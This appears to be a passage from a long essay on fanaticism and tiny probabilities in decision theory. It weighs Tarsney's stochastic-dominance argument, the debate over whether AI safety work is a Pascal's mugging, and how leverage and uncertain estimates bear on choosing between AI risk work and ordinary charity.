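In the next redesign, tickets 1 and 2 save two people each and every other ticket saves 1,002, and the rule again ranks the new machine higher for the same reason. After 1,000 redesigns, every ticket saves 1,000 people, so the last machine is identical to the first, even though the rule ranked each machine above the one before it.

Anyone who wants to block this argument must accept that some outcome is so good that nothing could improve on it, that a better outcome for certain is sometimes not preferable to a worse one, or that preferences may be cyclic. Tarsney thinks cyclic preferences are the easiest of these to accept, though still a serious problem. If the rule ignores only differences below one in a trillion, the cycle can be a trillion steps long, and nobody could exploit it in practice. The objection shows that the strict rule is incoherent, but unlike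 the rescue machine, it gives people who follow the rule little reason to worry.

### What rationality leaves open

Tarsney concludes that full fanaticism and the strict anti-fanatical rule are both irrational, and that rationality permits a range of attitudes between them. For example, a person can rationally maximise a bounded utility function and set its upper bound wherever they like, or have no settled preference between some long shots and safe bets.

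Gaps of the latter kind seem to allow another money pump. Suppose someone has no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and would still have none if the Paris job paid $100 less. They might swap the Paris job for the Rome job, and then the Rome job for the worse-paid Paris one. Tarsney treats preferences as intentions about future choices, and argues that a rational person who turns down the Paris job will intend not to go back to it for less money, so their earlier choice fills in the gap. The same idea helps with the blue and green tickets. A person who usually maximises expected value does not have to decide beforehand which results they would keep, as long as they do not plan to swap every one.

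The permission leaves more room for fanaticism than for anti-fanaticism. A rational person may agree with expected value theory about every comparison in any finite list of options, but they cannot agree with the strict anti-fanatical rule about every comparison in the finite list of redesigned machines, because the rule ranks those machines in a circle.

Tarsney calls this part of his case speculative and concedes that the view may permit too much. Someone deciding whether to fund a long shot learns only that either choice is permissible. Tarsney's next argument narrows the options considerably.

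### Uncertainty about everything else

Wilkinson's ancient Egypt case showed that uncertainty about value one cannot affect can make a long shot stochastically dominant. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2019) works out how widely this result holds.

Consider a gamble that has a 50% chance of causing one death, some chance of saving two people, and otherwise no effect. Its expected value is positive if the chance of saving the two is above 25%. Suppose the person choosing is 95% confident that the value of everything else in the universe lies within a range 1,000 lives wide. On one natural way of spreading out the rest of the probability, the gamble stochastically dominates doing nothing once the chance of saving the two exceeds about 25.2%. This means the gamble gives the world a better chance of reaching every possible level of value, so even a very risk-averse person must accept it.

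If the prize is 2,000 lives instead of two, the gamble has positive expected value once the chance of winning exceeds 0.025%, but it becomes dominant only at about 0.3%, twelve times as high. Dominance thus follows expected value closely only when the stakes are small compared with the background uncertainty.

Tarsney derives a simple rule for choosing between a modest sure gain and a tiny chance of an astronomical one. The long shot dominates if its probability is greater than roughly the sure gain divided by the spread of background value, meaning the width of the range that holds the middle half of the probability. If the spread is a trillion lives, an astronomically good long shot with odds of one in 100 billion dominates a safe bet that saves one person. At odds of one in a quadrillion, the long shot cannot dominate, however large its prize. Once the prize is far larger than the spread,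 increasing it further barely affects the comparison.

The rule assumes that the background value does not depend on the choice or the gamble's outcome. It also assumes that extreme totals do not become improbable too quickly, which Tarsney considers hard to deny for something as uncertain as the total value of the universe.

### What $3,500 buys

In the book, Tarsney applies the rule to a donor who could spend $3,500 on vitamin A supplements or on reducing the risk of extinction. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that saving one life with the supplements costs about that much.

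Tarsney bases a cautious estimate on a 2023 survey in which the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of accurate predictions, put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%. (The median expert on such risks said 6%.) He assumes that a tenth of this risk comes from biotechnology and that spending $250 billion would remove 1% of the biotechnology risk. The whole sum would then reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, and $3,500 would reduce it by 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. In 2017, Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated more optimistically that $100 billion could cut the risk by one percentage point.

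On expected value alone, even the cautious figure is more than enough. If humanity could go on to have 10¹⁷ more lives, the $3,500 saves 14,000 of them in expectation. Critics object that humanity might survive this century and die out in the next, so the future may be worth far less. Tarsney replies that a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of Bostrom's 10⁵² future lives would still leave 10³⁴ in expectation. Because this reply is fanatical, it will not persuade anyone who rejects fanaticism, but the argument from dominance does not depend on it.

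It does need the chance that the donation both prevents extinction and leads to an astronomically good future. Tarsney thinks it would be too pessimistic to give humanity less than a one-in-100 chance of realising most of its potential if it survives the century, so he divides both estimates by 100. The rule then gives the spread of background value that each would require:

| | Cautious estimate | Todd's estimate |
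|---|---|---|
| Reduction in extinction risk from $3,500 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| After the hundredfold discount | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Spread needed to dominate saving one life | about 700 trillion lives | about 290 billion lives |

Tarsney's lower bound for the actual spread falls between the last two numbers. The donation to reduce extinction risk therefore dominates on Todd's estimate but not on the cautious one. Tarsney expects a careful analysis to favour the donation, since even a 1% credence in figures as optimistic as Todd's would be enough. If returns stay constant, a larger budget would not change the comparison, because it would multiply the lives saved for sure and the reduction in risk by the same factor.

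This result is less secure than it sounds. The rule is accurate only to within about a factor of ten. Tarsney bases his lower bound on past life on Earth, and most of that bound comes from animals, whose numbers and welfare are extremely uncertain. He assumes that a typical vertebrate's life has at least a ten-thousandth of the value of a human life. If only past humans count, the spread he describes is on the order of billions of lives, and the donation fails on both estimates. Uncertainty about distant civilisations could make up the difference, but the choice between vitamin supplements and biosecurity would then depend on the possible size of alien populations.

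Tarsney also assumes that value is impartial and additive, meaning that the value of a world is the sum of the value of all the lives in it, with each life counting equally wherever and whenever it occurs. Tarsney argues in his 2019 paper that a person need only care about this total among other things, provided their other concerns are not too large by comparison. Someone who does not care about the total has no reason to let uncertainty about it influence their choices.

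The argument also stops applying when the probability is low enough relative to the sacrifice. You might be carrying a new pathogen that could wipe out humanity, without symptoms. If 10⁵² future lives are at stake, expected value theory might require you to wear full protective equipment to work every day and never go to a restaurant. The chance that this would save the world probably falls below Tarsney's threshold, because it is so small relative to what you would give up. If so, stochastic dominance does not require the precautions, no matter how many lives the future could hold.

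## Whether high-leverage AI safety work depends on tiny probabilities

Arguments over fanaticism matter for AI safety only if the probabilities in that field are tiny. People who disagree about this often have different probabilities in mind. Some mean the baseline risk, the probability of a catastrophe if one does not act, and others mean the probability of making the difference, the probability that one's action averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

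### The coin at the end of time

Ozy Brennan's *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues from the baseline risk of extinction. Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct within a decade. They gave figures like 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. None of them put the chance at one in a sextillion and said that the number of future lives made up for it. Brennan's own guess is about 1%, and people reason about 1% chances all the time.

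Thornley (2026) replies in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that this is the wrong probability. Suppose everyone knows that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a "bajillion", but he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When you object that this is a Pascal's mugging, he says it can't be, because the risk of hell is 50%.

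Paying him would send five more people to heaven in expectation, since the coin might have landed heads anyway. Most people would still refuse, because paying is so unlikely to change anything. The baseline probability of a catastrophe only sets an upper limit on the chance of averting it, since nobody can have a 10% chance of averting a catastrophe that had a 1% chance of happening. A baseline of one in a sextillion would therefore show that AI safety work is very unlikely to avert a catastrophe, but that could still be true with a baseline of 50%.

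Thornley thinks AI safety passes his own test because the outcome is still open and he estimates that his readers are at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. Those connections are weak evidence of influence, because millions of other people are just as close. An AI safety worker who commented on Brennan's essay thought the best version of the Pascal's mugging objection was that a typical person has a vanishingly small influence on the risk, even if the risk is substantial.

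*Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) conservatively estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk of extinction by at least one in 100,000, according to a summary of the paper. This assumes that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction within a century and that the money removes 1% of that risk. If returns are constant, a $10,000 donation has a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the difference. Raising the assumed risk of extinction from AI to 5%, the median expert estimate in the summary, increases the donation's chance to one in 200 million, which is still smaller than the probabilities people usually reason about.

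One person who responded to Thornley pointed out that the baseline argument is usually about what governments or societies should do. A society that took a large risk seriously could probably reduce it a lot, so for a society the two probabilities are fairly close. This is a good reason for a government to act, but someone choosing a career cannot direct a society's efforts.

Another commenter argued that small contributions add up. If 10,000 people each lower the risk by one in a million, together they lower it by one percentage point, and it would be absurd for all of them to refuse because each contribution is tiny. Kosonen makes a similar point about an approaching asteroid. Each of many defence systems has a tiny chance of stopping it, but if enough of them fire, they will almost certainly succeed. If every operator followed a rule of ignoring any state of the world in which their own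 action is very unlikely to matter, none would make the small sacrifice of firing, and the asteroid would hit.

Kosonen concludes that such a rule is much less plausible unless it takes other people's choices into account, in which case AI safety donors can count their collective effect too. A commenter on the summary objects that a consequentialist has no reason to care about the collective probability, because nobody can choose what the whole group does. This is a fair objection to treating the group's chances as one's own, but it doesn't make the rule more plausible, because people who follow it would still fail to stop the asteroid.

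Which probability matters also depends on how one limits the weight of tiny probabilities. Under tail discounting, a tiny reduction in a substantial risk keeps its full weight, so the baseline risk matters. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen argues that extinction is not among the extreme outcomes this method ignores, as long as better and worse outcomes are both likely enough. But a tail discounter would also have to pay Thornley's stranger, because heaven and hell each have a probability of about one half and paying slightly raises the probability of heaven. To refuse him, one needs a rule that discounts small differences in probability, and Tarsney showed that the strict version of this rule leads to cyclic preferences.

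### One in a million

Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, suggests that nobody should dismiss a probability of one in a million or more as Pascalian. People take precautions against risks of that size and consider doing so ordinary prudence. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of engine failure. Pilots still train for engine failure and plan for it in a briefing before each take-off, although skipping one briefing would raise the risk of a crash by much less than one in a million.

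Lewis also gives the examples of voting and searching for asteroids. On some estimates, the chance that one vote decides an election with N voters is between 1/N and 10/N, which is below one in a million when N is more than ten million. Astronomers search for asteroids large enough to devastate the planet, although the chance of such an impact is only about one in a million to one in ten million per century. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, likewise finds it hard to reject mainstream projects to protect the long-term future without also rejecting seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But he warns that it would be naive to prioritise preventing extinction when the odds are as low as one in a quadrillion.

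The comparison with seatbelts is limited because fastening one takes a second and a career takes decades. One commenter asked Thornley how large the probability must be to justify a career rather than a minor precaution. Tarsney's threshold similarly depends on the size of the sacrifice. A one-in-a-million chance may be plenty to justify a pre-flight briefing but too little to justify forty years of work, and whether it is enough depends on the benefit and the sacrifice as well as the probability.

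Whether a risk falls below a fixed threshold also depends on how one divides it up. Lewis estimates that crossing a road without looking carries about an eight-in-a-million chance of injury. Someone who did so every day for 80 years would have about a one-in-five chance of being hurt. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal’s Mugging* notes that an existential risk of 1 in 100 per century is also a risk of 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. With a threshold between those figures, whether the risk counts would depend on whether it is measured per century or per minute.

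People who defend thresholds also disagree about where to put them. Kosonen's interview mentions the naturalist Buffon, who chose one in 10,000 because that was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day. Monton's threshold is one in two quadrillion, which is 200 billion times lower. A $10,000 donation with a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting extinction falls between them.

Lewis therefore revises his test, suggesting that a probability is acceptable if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing up the effort. AI safety probably passes, because on Kosonen's conservative estimate $100 million of donations would be enough to reach that threshold. Paying muggers fails, since even a million payments would almost certainly achieve nothing if magic does not exist. Research on positronium also fails, since even a large amount of it would almost certainly achieve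 nothing if the universe has the wrong structure.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that even much smaller probabilities need not be Pascalian if they are well grounded. As an electorate grows, the chance of casting the decisive vote falls, but the number of people who benefit rises in proportion, so voting does not become less worthwhile. If astronomers had solid evidence that a new tracking programme had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, Chappell would take the calculation at face value. He reserves the word "Pascalian" for probabilities that people have more or less made up and that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis would rather reduce a doubtful estimate appropriately and then treat it like any other probability.

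Chappell's test is harder for AI safety work to pass than Lewis's. Airlines have records of engine failures and political scientists have records of close elections, but nobody has observed how often a research project averts an AI takeover. Kosonen assumes that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk. Choosing a low figure guards against optimism, but it doesn't provide the evidence Chappell asks for.

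A commenter on the forum version of Brennan's essay raised a different objection, arguing that the Pascalian probability is the chance that the future will contain septillions of people, rather than the risk of extinction or one's influence on it. A high risk of extinction makes such a future even less likely. The objection counts against the claim that astronomical stakes justify any reduction in risk, however small. But the case for AI safety may not need such stakes. According to the summary of Kosonen's paper, if the population levelled off at 11 billion, humanity would have to last only 265 years for a $10,000 donation to AI safety to save more lives in expectation than the same donation to the Against Malaria Foundation.

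### What leverage adds

None of these sources discusses whether aiming at a less likely scenario makes a long shot any more fanatical, so the reasoning that follows does not come from them.

Suppose again that short timelines have a probability of 0.2 and long ones 0.8. A researcher could lower the risk of takeover by five in a billion if timelines are short, or by one in a billion if they are long. Short-timeline work then has a one-in-a-billion chance of averting a takeover (0.2 × 5), and long-timeline work has a 0.8-in-a-billion chance (0.8 × 1). Someone who ignores odds this small should reject both and buy bednets, and has no reason to prefer work aimed at the more likely scenario.

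In this example, the work with more leverage is also more likely to succeed. Short timelines are less likely, but averting a takeover is worth the same in both scenarios, so the plan with the highest product of probability and leverage is also the one most likely to avert a takeover. A leverage argument favors a lower chance of a more valuable success only when success would be worth more in one scenario than in the other. MacAskill and Taylor's estimates suggest that the value of success differs only modestly between short and long timelines.

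Their scale for the value of the future runs from 0 to 1, so no effort can have a leverage above 1. This also limits how improbable a scenario can be and still take priority. Suppose one world is almost certain and a person's leverage there is one in a million. A rival world can take priority only if its probability is above one in a million, and even then the person would have to turn the worst future into the best one single-handedly. If the person's leverage in the rival world is one in 10,000, which is still very generous, that world's probability must be above one in 100.

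The limit weakens as one's leverage in the likely world falls. If a donor's leverage there is one in ten billion, the scale alone rules out only worlds less likely than that. If someone believes the likely world is doomed whatever they do, their leverage there is zero, so even the most improbable world can take priority.

The limit also assumes that the best achievable future is worth about the same in every world. Without that assumption, a world with a one-in-a-trillion probability can still take priority if its stakes are vast enough. Putting both worlds on a single scale from 0 to 1 does not help, because the ordinary world then takes up only a tiny part of the scale and one's leverage there shrinks in proportion. If stakes can differ without limit, a leverage argument is as fanatical as expected value theory. The timelines debate avoids this problem because it compares versions of the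 same world a few years or decades apart.

### How far to trust the estimates

A leverage argument can also fail because its estimates are unreliable, even when the probabilities are large. Holden Karnofsky explained the problem in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). A restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews averaging five. BeerAdvocate handled such cases by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to every beer. With the same formula, the restaurant with three reviews would score 3.97 and the other 4.70.

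Karnofsky applies the same idea to charity. Suppose someone expects from experience that the value of their actions varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. They then hear that an action is worth X, but this estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X. If both distributions are normal, the correct way to combine them is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. The prior expectation of zero gets a weight of 1 and the claim gets 1/X², so the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 1 is then worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so under these assumptions the mugger makes his offer less attractive by promising more.

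This result depends heavily on the assumption that the error grows as fast as the claim. If the error stayed at 1, a claim of 10 would still be worth 5. A normal distribution also gives almost no probability to actions thousands of times better than usual, and people in this debate disagree partly about how likely such actions are. Karnofsky later agreed that his adjustment rules out only those existential-risk charities that offer no strong case that they can make an impact.

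The adjustment can matter just as much for an ordinary leverage ratio. Suppose someone expects two plans to differ in leverage by about a factor of two, then estimates a ratio of five but thinks this could easily be wrong by a factor of five. If both factors are treated as one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, GiveWell's method gives a median ratio of about 1.3 and a mean of about 1.6. Both are well below the ratio that short-timeline work needs to come out ahead when long timelines are four times as likely as short ones. Brennan adds that when people compare many uncertain options, they have probably overestimated the one that looks best. The same problem is likely when people search through scenarios for the one with the highest leverage.

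Another approach is to give a low prior probability to any claim of enormous influence. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) attributes the reasoning to the economist Robin Hanson. In a world of N people, only a few can determine what happens to all N, so before seeing any evidence, one should put the chance of being such a person at roughly one in N. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. The mugger then gains nothing by promising to save more people, because the probability falls in proportion.

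But a large enough penalty makes evidence useless. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger opens a burning gap in the sky, and his victim still refuses to believe that five dollars could save a googolplex lives. A physicist then has to reject a well-confirmed theory of dark energy because it would allow humanity to have a googolplex descendants. Yudkowsky considers letting the victim pay in proportion to the evidence while remaining almost certain that the mugger is lying, but this doesn't satisfy him either.

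*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends such priors against the charge of motivated reasoning. Critics say that people should work out what is true before deciding what to do, whereas these priors start from a decision one dislikes. The essay answers that people also adopt Occam's razor without evidence, because they could not learn from experience without it. A commenter replied that other assumptions would allow learning too, so usefulness is a poor reason to choose this one. Still, the essay sensibly distinguishes arguments that give a positive reason to expect a small chance of success from arguments that nobody can rule success out.

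Yudkowsky does not think the penalty rules out work on existential risk. If the future could hold 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, the prior probability of being one of the roughly 100 billion humans who determine its fate is about 10⁻⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence can overcome that prior, and looking around provides far more evidence than that of living on Earth at this time. This shows that people alive today may be unusually influential, but a leverage estimate needs evidence that a particular project will work, which this argument does not provide.

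### Betting on improbable worlds

Yudkowsky thought in April 2022 that humanity had almost no chance of surviving advanced AI, and he expected some people to respond that they might as well assume their favourite plan would work, since everyone would die otherwise. He warned that people who reason this way go on to assume that each new unpleasant fact is false too, and soon find themselves planning for a world that has almost no chance of being real. He thought the worlds where humanity survives would be ones where people kept facing the actual situation and were ready to use unexpected good luck.

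Jeffrey Ladish replied in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, "outs" are the cards that could still win the game for a player who is losing badly, and the player should plan around drawing one. Ladish agreed that people should not assume comfortable but improbable things, but he distinguished these from things that must go right for humanity to survive. Any successful plan probably has several necessary parts, and he thought it reasonable to work on one of them even if the others will probably fail.

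The two positions are compatible if people multiply the probabilities of all the assumptions a plan depends on. Suppose a plan depends on short timelines, on a particular company being in the lead, and on that company listening to outside researchers. If each has an independent one-in-five chance of being true, all three hold only one time in 125. If each assumption makes the work four times as effective, the work has 64 times the leverage when all three hold, but its expected value is only about half that of work that does not depend on them. Someone who remembers only the last assumption will think the plan has a one-in-five chance of being relevant and overrate it by a factor of 25. The error is smaller if the assumptions tend to be true together.

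Ladish's advice follows the same arithmetic. If survival requires three independent things, each with a one-in-five chance, doubling the chance of one of them raises the probability of survival from 1 in 125 to 2 in 125. That gain of 0.8 percentage points may be well worth pursuing, but a researcher who assumes the other two things will happen will think the gain is 20 points.

Commenters on Ladish's essay objected that card players know their deck, whereas nobody knows what humanity's outs are. A promising plan may not be an out at all, and pursuing it may ruin outs that nobody has noticed. A hundred people who each pursue a different plan may get in each other's way. Someone replied to Thornley that a small chance of averting catastrophe comes with a small chance of causing one, and that many people in the field think some respected projects increase the risk. If a project has a six-in-a-billion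 chance of averting a takeover and a five-in-a-billion chance of causing one, it reduces the risk by only one in a billion on net, and an error of 25% in either figure could make it harmful.
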